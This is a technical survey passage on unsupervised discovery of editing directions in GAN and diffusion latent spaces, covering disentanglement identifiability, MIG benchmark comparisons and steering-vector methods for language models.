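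In *Rayleigh EigenDirections (REDs)*, Balakrishnan, Gadde and colleagues choose the direction that most changes one set of image features while barely changing another. The features can be as complex as a person's identity or all the pixels in a region. This method gives users a defined edit, but they have to specify both sets of features.

### What curved paths gained

WarpedGANSpace learns curved paths without such a target. For each edit, Tzelepis and colleagues train a function

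f(z) = Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−γᵢ‖z − sᵢ‖²)

which describes a landscape of hills and valleys over the latent space. The points sᵢ are their centres, αᵢ sets their height or depth, and γᵢ sets how narrow they are. An edit moves z in the direction in which f rises fastest, so the direction depends on z. The hills and valleys come in pairs, and if they are very wide, the paths become almost straight. Training uses the same guessing task as Voynov and Babenko's straight directions.

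The comparison below tests the two methods on a progressive GAN trained on celebrity faces, over paths of equal length. The share is the intended property's fraction of all measured correlations, and the range is how much the property changed.

| Edit | Share, straight | Share, curved | Range, straight | Range, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the head sideways | 0.24 | 0.32 | 18.9° | 43.7° |
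| Tilting the head up or down | 0.25 | 0.38 | 8.3° | 22.5° |
| Smile | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Race (as a classifier scores it) | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Hair | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Curved paths more than doubled the range of head movement. They also raised the share for every property except race, although most of these gains were modest. The hair edit became much less tied to identity, whose share fell from 0.43 to 0.23.

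It isn't clear how much of this comes from the curvature. The curved model has many more parameters per edit, and a steeper straight direction would also increase the range. The guessing task may also reward a shortcut. Every path for one edit climbs the same landscape, so different starting codes can drift toward the same peak, which makes the edit easier to recognize but not necessarily purer. Tzelepis and colleagues also trained curved paths in StyleGAN2's W, where the reconstructor identified 99.8% of edits correctly, but they report no straight-line result for comparison.

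Extending the range of an edit can make the images less realistic. *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks* (2019) trained straight and curved paths in BigGAN to imitate a requested amount of zoom. The straight paths zoomed less than requested, but their images looked more realistic than those from the curved paths.

Curved edits also have the problem that their order can change the result, whereas adding two fixed vectors to a code gives the same result in either order. On a globe, going 1,000 km north and then 1,000 km east leads to a different place from going the same distances east and then north. Similarly, adding a smile and then turning the head could produce a different face from turning the head first.

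Aoshima and Matsubara (2023), in *Deep Curvilinear Editing*, remove this dependence on order. They train an invertible network h that maps the latent space to another space of the same size, make a straight edit there, and map the result back:

z′ = h⁻¹( h(z) + αe_k )

where e_k is the k-th coordinate direction. Several edits simply add up inside the brackets, so their order can't matter. Aoshima and Matsubara report better disentanglement and image quality than earlier methods achieved. Independence of order does not itself guarantee disentanglement, since even the most entangled fixed vectors have it.

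### A curve as a map of W

*Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization* (Vali and Bäckström, 2024) uses a curve to find directions rather than to make edits. It fits a chain of straight segments as closely as possible to the codes in W. Training starts with four corner points and repeatedly doubles their number, up to 4,096.

Neighbouring corners usually produce similar images. In a StyleGAN2 trained without labels on small photographs from ten classes, images of the same class appeared next to each other along the chain. However, the share of corners a class takes up can depend on how many corners training starts with. Horses took up about a quarter of the corners when training started with four, but not when it started with eight or sixteen.

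To find an edit, the user looks along the chain for two neighbouring images that differ in one respect, such as whether the face is smiling. The vector between those two corners becomes the editing direction, and the user moves other codes along it in a straight line. Unlike in GANSpace, the directions don't have to be perpendicular. Four corners were enough to find head rotation, but the directions for smiling and hair colour came from a chain of 4,096, which is a lot of images to look through.

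Vali and Bäckström calculated the same kind of correlation shares for StyleGAN2 faces, using seven properties. The shares for the intended property are listed below, and a dash means the comparison had no direction for that property from that method.

| Edit | GANSpace | SeFa | LatentCLR | Space-filling curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.63 | 0.74 | – | 0.87 |
| Age | – | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
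| Smile | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Race | – | 0.37 | – | 0.52 |
| Turning the head | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The curve's directions score best for gender and race, but not for the other three edits. They did better when twenty participants ranked edits of 100 faces, clearly winning for smile, hair colour, age, baldness and race, and roughly tying with GANSpace for rotation and with SeFa for gender. Some of this advantage may come from selection, since Vali and Bäckström chose their directions from thousands of segments but examined only SeFa's first 25 directions.

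### Local directions in diffusion models

A diffusion model has no compact latent code like w. Many of these models remove noise with a U-Net, which compresses the noisy image to a small set of activations, called the bottleneck, and then expands it again. The bottleneck activations can take the place of W, but the U-Net produces a new set at every denoising step.

*Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) applies the local method to the first half of the U-Net. It computes the Jacobian of the map from the noisy image to the bottleneck, then edits the noisy image along the leading singular vectors. Most edits changed one attribute, and the directions were fairly consistent across images. Edits at early steps changed coarse features and edits at late steps changed fine detail, much as StyleGAN's early and late layers do.

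In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2024) edit the activations at the denoiser's bottleneck. They apply PCA to these activations to find directions that work across images, as in GANSpace. For directions specific to one image, they use the singular vectors of the Jacobian from the bottleneck to the denoiser's output.

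The bottleneck is not essential for finding editing directions. In *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use the Jacobian of the model's prediction of the clean image with respect to the noisy image. Over a range of noise levels, they found that this prediction is close to linear around a given noisy image and that the important singular vectors span only a few dimensions. A single step along one of these vectors can edit a chosen region without further training, and the direction can transfer to other images.

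## Whether the directions recover the true factors of variation

Classifier scores and user ratings can show that an edit looks clean, but not that a set of directions matches the factors that generated the images. To test for that match, researchers have trained StyleGAN2 on artificial datasets whose factors are all known and compared its directions with those factors.

### Why images alone do not determine the factors

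Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled images cannot determine a set of independent factors without further assumptions. An example with two Gaussian factors shows the problem. Suppose a generator draws a shape from two independent standard Gaussian numbers, z₁ for its brightness and z₂ for its width. Now define

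u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

u₁ and u₂ each have a variance of (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Jointly Gaussian numbers with zero covariance are independent, so u₁ and u₂ are independent standard Gaussian numbers. Another generator could start from u₁ and u₂, convert them back to z₁ and z₂, and draw the same shape. It would produce the same images with the same frequencies, but raising u₁ would make the shape brighter and wider. Someone who sees only the images can't tell which pair of numbers they came from.

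This other generator still has directions that each change a single factor, at 45° to its axes, although they can't be identified from the images. A different change of coordinates can eliminate such directions. Suppose every code is rotated around the origin by an angle that grows with its distance from the origin. Each circle of codes maps onto itself, so the distribution stays Gaussian, but straight lines become curves, so no fixed vector changes only brightness.

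Knowing that the true factors are independent and non-Gaussian isn't enough to recover them. Suppose two independent factors are each spread evenly between 0 and 1. We can stretch each one so that it becomes Gaussian, rotate the pair by 45°, and squash both back to the original range. The new numbers are again independent and evenly spread, but each depends on both of the original factors. For example, the pair (0.84, 0.5) stretches to (1, 0), rotates to (0.71, 0.71) and ends up at (0.76, 0.76).

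The theorem of Locatello and colleagues states that, for any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many such changes of coordinates exist in which every new coordinate depends on every old one almost everywhere. A 1999 theorem had already constructed alternative solutions. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) explains that the newer theorem shows the alternatives can be completely entangled with the true factors. More data doesn't help, because even knowing the exact distribution of images wouldn't resolve the ambiguity.

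Locatello and colleagues conclude that unsupervised disentanglement requires assuming that the model is biased toward some solutions over others and that, for the given data, the favored solution is the true one. They also trained more than 12,000 autoencoders, using six methods on seven datasets, and found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels. The random seed and regularization strength affected disentanglement more than the choice of method did.

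The theorem still applies to GANSpace and SeFa. They work from a trained generator instead of a set of images, but the generator itself learned only from images. If its directions match the true factors, the reason must be StyleGAN's architecture, its training, or the data.

### A test with known factors

Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models*, trained StyleGAN2 on four datasets with known factors: Cars3D (17,568 images, three factors), 3D Shapes (480,000 images, six factors), MPI3D (1,036,800 images, seven factors) and Isaac3D (737,280 images, nine factors). They trained eight generators, differing only in random seed, on each of the first three datasets and ran every discovery method with five seeds on each of these generators. They trained one generator on Isaac3D.

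Generated images have no factor labels, so the test needs a way to read the directions from the dataset's own images. It takes four steps:

1. A discovery method finds ten perpendicular directions in W, which become the columns of a matrix N.
2. The generator produces 500,000 images, and the program records the ten numbers wN for each one, which are the positions of its code w along the ten directions.
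3. An encoder network learns to predict these ten numbers from the image.
4. The encoder processes images from the dataset, and the program compares its output with the known factors.

The study tests GANSpace, SeFa, Voynov and Babenko's trained directions, and a new method called DeepSpectral. SeFa considers only the affine maps that turn w into styles. DeepSpectral uses the ten leading singular vectors of the Jacobian of the full map from w to a deeper layer, computed at one fixed code, the w that the mapping network produces from z = 0. The user has to choose the layer, so Khrulkov and colleagues tried two intermediate layers and the final image, and averaged the scores.

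They score the match with the mutual information gap, or MIG. For each factor k, the program computes how many bits of information each of the ten coordinates carries about it. If the best coordinate carries I₁ bits, the next best carries I₂ bits, and the factor's entropy is H bits, then

MIG = average over factors k of (I₁ − I₂)/H

A factor with four equally likely values has an entropy of 2 bits. If the best coordinate carries 1.5 bits of information about it and the next best carries 0.5, that factor contributes (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5 to the score. A perfect score of 1 requires that each factor has one coordinate that determines it and that no other coordinate carries information about it.

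MIG penalizes a factor that is spread over several coordinates, but not a coordinate that carries several factors. It can also be harsh on a factor that needs more than one coordinate. For example, one of the factors in Cars3D is the model of car, which has no natural order, so a single coordinate may be unable to represent it well.

The average MIG scores were as follows, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

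| Method | Cars3D | 3D Shapes | MPI3D | Isaac3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANSpace | 0.143 ± 0.029 | 0.188 ± 0.070 | 0.160 ± 0.022 | 0.190 ± 0.010 |
| SeFa | 0.137 ± 0.017 | 0.216 ± 0.073 | 0.198 ± 0.030 | 0.448 ± 0.005 |
| DeepSpectral | 0.098 ± 0.058 | 0.398 ± 0.086 | 0.155 ± 0.053 | 0.352 ± 0.070 |
| Trained directions | 0.107 ± 0.050 | 0.160 ± 0.061 | 0.073 ± 0.039 | 0.140 ± 0.043 |

No method scores best on every dataset. DeepSpectral has by far the best score on 3D Shapes and the worst on Cars3D, where GANSpace scores slightly better than SeFa. Voynov and Babenko's directions score poorly on most datasets, but the comparison may be unfair to them because Khrulkov and colleagues trained only ten directions, and in the original experiments, small sets were less interpretable. The method also doesn't rank its directions, so it gives no way to pick the best ten from a larger set.

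All the scores are low in absolute terms. A MIG of 0.2 means that, on average, the best coordinate leads the next best by only a fifth of the information needed to determine the factor. The scores also vary considerably between runs on the same dataset, so the result from any one trained generator depends partly on chance.

The highest-scoring models did better than these averages. In the best one for 3D Shapes, every direction was almost perfectly clean except those for the object's shape and size. Colours and lighting were generally easier to find than physical properties such as the rotation of the robot in Isaac3D. Picking the highest-scoring model requires labels.

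### Comparison with models built for disentanglement

On Isaac3D, Khrulkov and colleagues compare their results with InfoStyleGAN, a StyleGAN trained with InfoGAN's additional reward for preserving part of the latent code. The larger version of InfoStyleGAN scored 0.328 and the smaller one 0.404 ± 0.085, compared with 0.448 for SeFa on an ordinary StyleGAN2. SeFa's standard deviation of 0.005 comes from a single generator, so it leaves out variation between generators, which is the largest source. The results show that an extra disentanglement term isn't necessary to reach this level, but not that SeFa is reliably better than InfoStyleGAN.

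StyleGAN2's directions also scored about as well as most of the autoencoders in the study by Locatello and colleagues, and their scores usually varied less between runs. Khrulkov and colleagues had to read most of the autoencoder scores off published plots, so the comparison is approximate. The lower variation matters because a user without labels can't tell a good run from a bad one.

The study's title calls these generators "non-disentangled" models because no term in their loss refers to a factor of variation. But their training used path length regularization and style mixing, and the study includes no experiments without them. It does include a test on 3D Shapes of a progressive GAN, which has no mapping network.

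| Method, on 3D Shapes | StyleGAN2 | Progressive GAN |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpectral | 0.398 | 0.138 |
| SeFa | 0.216 | 0.110 |
| Trained directions | 0.160 | 0.106 |

Khrulkov and colleagues attribute the lower scores to less realistic generated images, since the encoder is trained on these and then applied to real ones. The lack of an intermediate space like W could be just as important.

### DisCo

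Ren and colleagues train the directions and the encoder together, in a method called DisCo (disentanglement via contrast). It starts with 64 directions. Moving a code w by an amount ε along direction a_d changes the encoder's output by

v = | E(G(w + ε·a_d)) − E(G(w)) |

where E is the encoder, G is the generator, and the bars take the absolute value of each coordinate. As in LatentCLR, a contrastive loss pulls together changes that come from the same direction and pushes the others apart.

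DisCo adds a term to this called the domination loss, which pushes each v to have a single large coordinate. To handle directions that duplicate each other, DisCo also stops pushing two changes apart if they are very similar, and treats them as coming from the same direction.

Ren and colleagues reran the other methods on their own generators, with 25 runs per method. The table gives the average MIG. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE are autoencoders with an extra penalty for dependence between coordinates.

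| Method | Cars3D | 3D Shapes | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.142 | 0.434 | 0.099 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.080 | 0.406 | 0.114 |
| GANSpace | 0.136 | 0.121 | 0.163 |
| SeFa | 0.083 | 0.307 | 0.183 |
| DeepSpectral | 0.118 | 0.356 | 0.093 |
| Trained directions | 0.086 | 0.168 | 0.097 |
| DisCo | 0.179 | 0.512 | 0.222 |

DisCo has the best score on all three datasets. The scores of the older methods differ from those of Khrulkov and colleagues, even though both teams used the same architecture. On 3D Shapes, SeFa rose from 0.216 to 0.307 and GANSpace fell from 0.188 to 0.121, so gaps of this size between methods mean little. The autoencoder scores are no more stable. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, report 0.298 for FactorVAE on 3D Shapes, where Ren and colleagues report 0.434 after searching for the best settings.

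Part of DisCo's lead may come from how the encoder arranges its output. On one 3D Shapes generator, MIG was 0.134 with the contrastive loss alone, 0.296 with the domination loss added, and 0.547 with the rule for duplicates added as well. Over the same steps, a score for whether each coordinate depends on only one factor rose only from 0.632 to 0.730. The domination loss rewards an encoder for responding to each direction with one coordinate, which is close to what MIG measures, so the directions themselves may have improved less than MIG suggests.

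Other metrics reverse the ranking. The FactorVAE score measures how well a simple classifier can identify, from the encoder's output, which factor stayed fixed across a group of images. SeFa scores 0.951 to DisCo's 0.877 on 3D Shapes, and 0.523 to 0.371 on MPI3D. Ren and colleagues acknowledge the disagreement but argue that DisCo's images look better disentangled.

Experiments with DisCo also provide some of the cleanest evidence that W is more disentangled than Z. With the same settings on 3D Shapes, DisCo had a MIG of 0.547 in W and 0.242 in Z. Image quality can't explain this gap, though it might explain the one for the progressive GAN. However, the test used only one random seed.

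FFHQ faces have no known factors of variation, so Ren and colleagues used classifiers to score how well edits changed one attribute while preserving the rest. Averaged over age, smile, baldness and blond hair, DisCo scored 0.591, Voynov and Babenko's directions 0.549, SeFa 0.534, DeepSpectral 0.531 and GANSpace 0.517. DisCo was well behind Voynov and Babenko's directions on age, so its lead comes from the other three attributes.

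DisCo is not guaranteed to find the true factors, and it depends heavily on the encoder. Replacing the small encoder with a much larger ResNet-50 cut MIG from 0.562 to 0.03. Ren and colleagues think the larger network can distinguish a direction that changes one factor from a direction that changes that factor and another, so training does not push it to separate them. But the larger network ended with a higher training loss, 0.725 compared with 0.550. An easy entangled solution should have given a low loss, so the training may have gone wrong instead.

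### What makes some directions special

Each of these methods can return a particular set of directions only if something distinguishes that set from its rotations. The methods rely on different asymmetries to make this distinction.

| Method | What has to be unequal or irregular |
|---|---|
| PCA, as in GANSpace | The variance of the codes must differ between directions |
| SeFa | The affine maps must amplify some directions more than others |
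| DeepSpectral | The generator, up to the chosen layer, must amplify some directions more than others |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | The coordinates must not be Gaussian |

An asymmetry makes the answer unique, but not necessarily correct. PCA, for example, returns the true factors only if they lie along perpendicular directions in W, vary independently, and have different variances. The factors in 3D Shapes vary independently, since every combination appears equally often. But three of the six are the colours of the wall, floor and object. If their variances in W are similar, PCA will mix them, which might be one reason for GANSpace's low scores on this dataset.

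3D Shapes is close to ideal for DeepSpectral, whose singular vectors change the output in perpendicular ways. Recolouring the wall and recolouring the floor are also perpendicular changes, because they affect different pixels. But changing an object's shape and changing its size both alter the pixels around its edge, so these changes can overlap. This fits the results, in which shape and size were the two factors the best model failed to separate.

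Methods that compare the effects of directions across many codes, such as DisCo, can also use differences in the size of a coordinate's effect from code to code. Suppose one unit of z₁ raises brightness by 2 at one code and by 1 at another, while one unit of z₂ always raises width by 1. A step of 1 along z₁ changes brightness and width by (2, 0) at the first code and (1, 0) at the second. These changes point the same way, so their cosine is 1. A step of 1 along both coordinates gives (2, 1) and (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.95. The pure direction has a more consistent effect, so a contrastive loss favours it. The objection that mixed directions are as easy to tell apart as pure ones therefore fails for some generators.

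Ren and colleagues measured the contrastive loss on StyleGAN2 with different sets of directions. The loss settled at 0.550 with the directions fixed at disentangled ones, and at 0.725 with them fixed at mixtures of those same directions. When they then allowed the mixtures to change, the loss fell to 0.526.

Path length regularization works against several of these asymmetries. If it succeeded completely, the generator would be an isometry up to a constant scale, so every step of a given size would change the image by the same amount. The Jacobian of the whole generator would have no leading singular vectors, so DeepSpectral could not find any directions from the final image. The rate at which a factor changes would also no longer vary between codes. Only the distribution of w could still single out a direction, through unequal variances or a non-Gaussian shape.

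SeFa could still return directions, because it uses only the first step of the generator, the affine maps. Later layers can cancel unequal gains in these maps, in which case the directions would reflect how the generator splits its computation between layers and need not correspond to anything in the images.

Actual StyleGAN2 generators are far from this extreme because the penalty only weakly equalizes the directions at a given code. DeepSpectral got its best result with generators trained with path length regularization, so their singular values evidently still differed enough to be useful.

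### When the factors can be recovered

Isometry prevents methods that rely on unequal effects from finding the factors, but it also rules out most of the false solutions in the impossibility theorem. If two sets of coordinates describe the same images, and equal steps in either set always cause equal changes in the image, then the map between them preserves the length of every curve. The map can therefore only be a rotation, perhaps combined with a reflection and a shift. If the factors are also independent and non-Gaussian, ICA can find the right rotation.

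*When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?* (Horan, Richardson and Weiss, 2021) turned this into a theorem and a method. The method uses Hessian eigenmaps, an existing technique that applies PCA to each image and its nearest neighbours, then combines the results into one set of coordinates for the whole dataset. With unlimited data from an isometric generator, this recovers the factors up to a linear map, y = Az + b, and ICA then undoes A. The theorem still holds if each factor is rescaled separately, for instance if equal changes in the image correspond to equal steps in the logarithm of an object's position.

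The method was tested on eight small datasets of StyleGAN2 images. Each dataset contained 3,000 images, generated by varying two GANSpace components, such as a cat's pose and fur colour, with all other components set to zero. On one cat dataset, the recovered coordinates had an average correlation of 0.970 with the true ones, compared with 0.390 for one autoencoder. The method succeeded on all eight datasets, while the autoencoders did no better than plain PCA on the pixels.

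This is good evidence that small slices of W are close enough to isometric, though not exactly so. On the same cat images, the correlation between distances in the recovered coordinates and distances in pixels was 0.683 for nearby pairs. But Horan and colleagues guaranteed the other assumption by drawing the two coordinates independently from a uniform distribution, whereas the actual codes in W are much closer to Gaussian. The "true factors" are also GANSpace's own components, so the test cannot show whether those components match the factors in the photographs. And 3,000 images can densely cover two dimensions, but not dozens.

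Later work examines how far the isometry condition can be relaxed. A generator is identifiable if its images and the stated assumptions determine the factors uniquely, apart from their order and scale. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) compares several conditions on the Jacobian, assuming the factors are independent.

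| Condition on the generator | Meaning for the Jacobian | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal | Equal singular values at each code, but the scale can vary between codes | Identifiable for three or more factors if at most one is Gaussian |
| Orthogonal | Perpendicular columns of any length | No small local change can produce another solution |
| Volume-preserving | Determinant of 1 | Not identifiable |

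Conformal maps preserve angles, which leaves very little freedom in three or more dimensions. Volume-preserving maps leave much more, since they can stir the latent space like a fluid. Orthogonal maps lie in between. Buchholz and colleagues expect them to be identifiable in typical cases, but give exceptions. For example, if images form a round Gaussian cloud, horizontal and vertical position are independent, and steps along them are perpendicular. The same is true of distance from the centre and angle, so the orthogonality condition can't be used to choose between these two descriptions.

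Simon and colleagues prove that orthogonal generators are identifiable under some technical conditions. One requires the generator to be well-behaved up to the edge of the latent space. Another requires, roughly, that changing several factors together doesn't cause interactions that are invisible when each changes alone. The proof covers independent factors if at most one is Gaussian, and dependent factors if every combination of their values can occur. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which rules out recovery only without such assumptions.

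Simon and colleagues also tested whether orthogonality matters in practice. An ordinary autoencoder of this kind adds independent noise to each latent coordinate, which indirectly encourages the coordinates to have perpendicular effects on the image. They replaced this noise with a more flexible kind that doesn't encourage perpendicular effects, but still trained the coordinates to be independent. MIG fell from 0.228 to 0.062 on 3D Shapes and from 0.107 to 0.044 on dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes. So independence by itself did not produce the disentanglement in these models.

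*Mechanistic Independence* (2025) treats orthogonality as one of a broader class of constraints on the generator that can make factors identifiable without strong assumptions about their distribution.

### Which assumptions StyleGAN meets

StyleGAN2 meets the isometry condition only approximately. Its path length penalty mainly evens out the overall scale between codes, and that scale still varied by about 21% in the generator for brain scans. The conformal condition allows the scale to vary but requires equal singular values at each code, which this penalty enforces only weakly. The original StyleGAN has no such penalty, and StyleGAN3 turned it off.

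The non-Gaussian condition fails completely in Z. It is doubtful in W, where most of the departure from a Gaussian seems to come from the mapping network's last operation rather than from factors such as age or pose.

The theorems also assume one latent coordinate per factor, no random noise in the generator, and a different image for every code. W has 512 coordinates even when the dataset has six factors, and StyleGAN adds noise after every convolution. Some factors, such as object shape, aren't continuous. So no existing theorem guarantees that the directions found in StyleGAN are the true factors, even on 3D Shapes.

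The result for dependent factors requires a dataset that contains every combination of its factors. 3D Shapes meets this condition, but a dataset of faces may not. The argument for the mapping network starts from a dataset that lacks a combination, such as long-haired men. Codes that fill a square with one corner missing violate the condition, because rescaling gender and hair length separately can't fill in the corner. If long-haired men are merely rare, the condition holds with unlimited data. But FFHQ has only 70,000 photographs, and a generator trained on them may treat a rare combination much like one that never occurs.

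## Finding steering directions in language models without labels

Adding a vector to a network's internal code also works in language models, where researchers call the added vector a steering vector. All three ways of finding StyleGAN directions without labels (principal components, factorized weights and trained directions) have counterparts for finding steering vectors. Some counterparts apply the same calculation to different numbers, while others share only the general idea.

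### Adding a vector to the residual stream

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one by a vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors of the current and earlier tokens and adds the result to the current one, so a running total moves up the stack. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In GPT-2 XL it has 1,600 numbers per token. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an unembedding matrix U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The higher a token's score, the more likely it is to come next. Steering changes the vector h at some layer to

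h′ = h + αv

and lets the later layers continue from there. If those layers ignored the change, v would reach the end unaltered and add αUv to the scores, apart from a rescaling step just before U. In practice they respond to it, and each new token then becomes part of the input for the next.

The formula is the same as for a StyleGAN edit, but in StyleGAN a single w determines the whole image, apart from details set by the noise inputs. A language model has a separate h for every token at every layer, and its text also depends on how tokens are randomly sampled.

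Steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks can encode high-level concepts and behaviours as directions in activation space (*In-Distribution Steering*, 2025). This is close to the StyleGAN paper's definition of disentanglement, in which each factor has its own linear subspace. The hypothesis doesn't require the directions to be perpendicular.

The usual way to find a direction is supervised. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) gives the basic formula:

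v = mean(activations with the property) − mean(activations without it)

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, made a steering vector from a single pair of prompts. They ran "Love" and "Hate" through a model, subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at one layer, scaled the difference, and added it at the same layer while the model processed a new prompt. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered one with a declaration of love. A vector for weddings, added at the best layer of GPT-2 XL, put wedding words into more than 90% of continuations, compared with about 2% without it. The vector worked even when added at the first layer, was most effective at layer 6, and became less effective at later layers. However, Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering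 Vectors in Language Models*, reports that the effects of steering vectors vary from one sample to the next.

This is the same computation as the "turn" vector that Radford and colleagues built in 2015 from faces looking left and right. Turner and colleagues cite earlier work on image editing, in particular a direction that adds a smile, but they don't say that it gave them the idea. A variant of this method trains a linear classifier on the activations and uses the vector perpendicular to its boundary, as InterFaceGAN does with latent codes.

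Researchers can isolate a property more easily in text than in photographs, because they can write two prompts that differ only in that property. Most of what the prompts share cancels out when one prompt's activations are subtracted from the other's. In photographs, older people wear glasses more often, so the average old face minus the average young face includes some glasses.

Parallel translations provide such pairs almost for free. Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, wanted to stop models from answering in the wrong language. They averaged a model's activations over the same sentences in each language, which gives a vector v_l for language l. Averaging these over all the languages gives a content vector c, and the language's own direction is

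r_l = v_l − c

The only label is the language of each sentence, which the translated collection already records. To move an answer from French to German, the method adds a scaled version of r_German − r_French. The content vector cancels in this subtraction, leaving the ordinary difference of means. In tests on 18 languages with versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, the method reduced answers in the wrong language and largely preserved task performance.

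### Principal components of activations

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, applied PCA to a language model's activations. Their method has three steps:

1. Choose a set of texts and put each one into a template that asks about a concept, such as how much truthfulness the text contains.
2. Run the model and record the activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the resulting vectors in pairs and apply PCA to the differences. The first component is the direction for the concept.

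Between 5 and 128 texts are usually enough.

If the pairs are random, step 3 is ordinary PCA on the activations, because the difference between two independent vectors with covariance matrix C has covariance 2C, which has the same principal components as C. GANSpace also applies PCA to random codes in W. Those codes cover everything the generator can produce, whereas Zou and colleagues choose the texts and the question so that one concept accounts for much of the variation.

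For behaviours such as honesty, the two prompts in a pair contain the same text, but only one calls for the behaviour, so the pairs are not random. Zou and colleagues also reverse the sign of every other difference, because PCA first subtracts the average. Without the reversal, this would remove what the pairs have in common. Suppose that four pairs give the differences (3, 1), (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, −1), where the first coordinate comes from the behaviour and the second is noise. Their average is (3, 0). Subtracting it leaves variation only in the second coordinate, so PCA would return the noise. Reversing the first and third differences gives (−3, −1), (3, 1), (−3, 1) and (3, −1). The average is then zero, and the variance is 9 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, so PCA returns the behaviour.

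The difference of means would have given the same direction, so PCA with contrasting prompts is close to the supervised method, and whoever writes the prompts supplies the labels.

Zou and colleagues also use labelled examples in the final step, because PCA can't determine which end of a component means "true" or which layer works best. They used 25 for TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions. Averaged over three sizes of Llama 2, choosing the answer furthest along the truthfulness direction was right 57% to 61% of the time, depending on which texts they had used to find the direction. Choosing the answer to which the model gave the highest probability was right 32% of the time, and relying on the model's own ratings of each answer's truthfulness was right 47% of the time.

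This shows that the direction carries information about truth, but not that adding the vector makes a model truthful. Zou and colleagues note that a direction useful for reading activations may not be useful for control. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) similarly notes that PCA and the difference of means find directions that separate two groups but don't necessarily control behaviour. GANSpace has the same limitation, because the spread of codes in W may not match how much the images vary.

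Zou and colleagues cite Radford, Shen and others on editing images through latent spaces, and they include StyleGAN3 in a figure of networks that develop internal structure without being explicitly trained to. Neither passage mentions GANSpace or traces their use of PCA to image editing.

### Components of persona

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used PCA to map the characters that a chat model can play. They had another language model write a list of 275 roles, such as jester, consultant and ghost, with five prompts for each role. They paired each prompt with each of 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role, and used a further model to discard answers that didn't fit the role. They then averaged the activations over the remaining answers, treating full and partial performances of a role separately, and applied PCA to the resulting 377 to 463 role vectors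 per model.

The first component runs from fantastical or dramatic characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as reviewer and consultant. It was very similar in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with correlations above 0.92 between the models' rankings of the roles. The second component matched well only between Qwen and Llama, where it runs from collective beings such as a swarm to individuals such as a teenager. The third had little in common across all three models, and Lu and colleagues put question marks after their names for it.

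Between 4 and 19 components explain 70% of the variance among the role vectors. This understates the complexity of the space, because averaging over hundreds of answers removes most of the variation within a role. On ordinary chat responses, the persona components explain only 19% to 34% of the variance in the activations.

The models' default assistant lies within 3% of one end of the range that the roles cover on the first component, but much nearer the middle on the next nine. Lu and colleagues therefore also computed a difference of means, the default assistant minus the average role. At the middle layer, its cosine with the first component was above 0.71 in every model. This is strong agreement, since two unrelated directions in a space this large would have a cosine near zero. The two vectors could still be almost 45° apart, so they are not interchangeable in principle, but they worked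 equally well for steering. Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on other roles, and steering further often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

Lu and colleagues recommend the difference of means for other models, because the first principal component may not always be this axis. The calculation is the same as GANSpace's, but here the list of roles determines what can vary, so adding many similar roles would change the components. Nobody labels an axis in advance, but the prompts and the model that judges the answers still provide supervision.

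### Style axes from repeated sampling

A closer counterpart of GANSpace appeared in September 2026. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, use neither contrasting prompts nor a list of roles. They give a model one prompt, such as a request to announce a successful project launch, and let the randomness of sampling provide the variation. The method has five steps:

1. The model answers the same prompt 30 times, with sampling set to give fairly varied answers (a temperature of 0.9).
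2. The program runs each answer through the model again and averages the activations of its tokens at the second-to-last layer, which gives one vector per answer.
3. PCA on the 30 vectors gives the two largest components.
4. The program adds each component to the activations with a strength of 0.6 and then −0.6, and generates a text at each extreme. Beyond about 0.75, texts could become repetitive or ungrammatical.
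5. Another language model, Llama 3 8B, compares the two texts, names the difference in one word, and decides which end has more of it.

One axis for the project launch was named "formality". The text at its negative end opens with "Hey Team!" and the text at its positive end with "Greetings esteemed colleagues".

None of this requires training. But the axes get their names from a model that learned from human text, as in CLIP2StyleGAN, so their meanings still depend on human categories.

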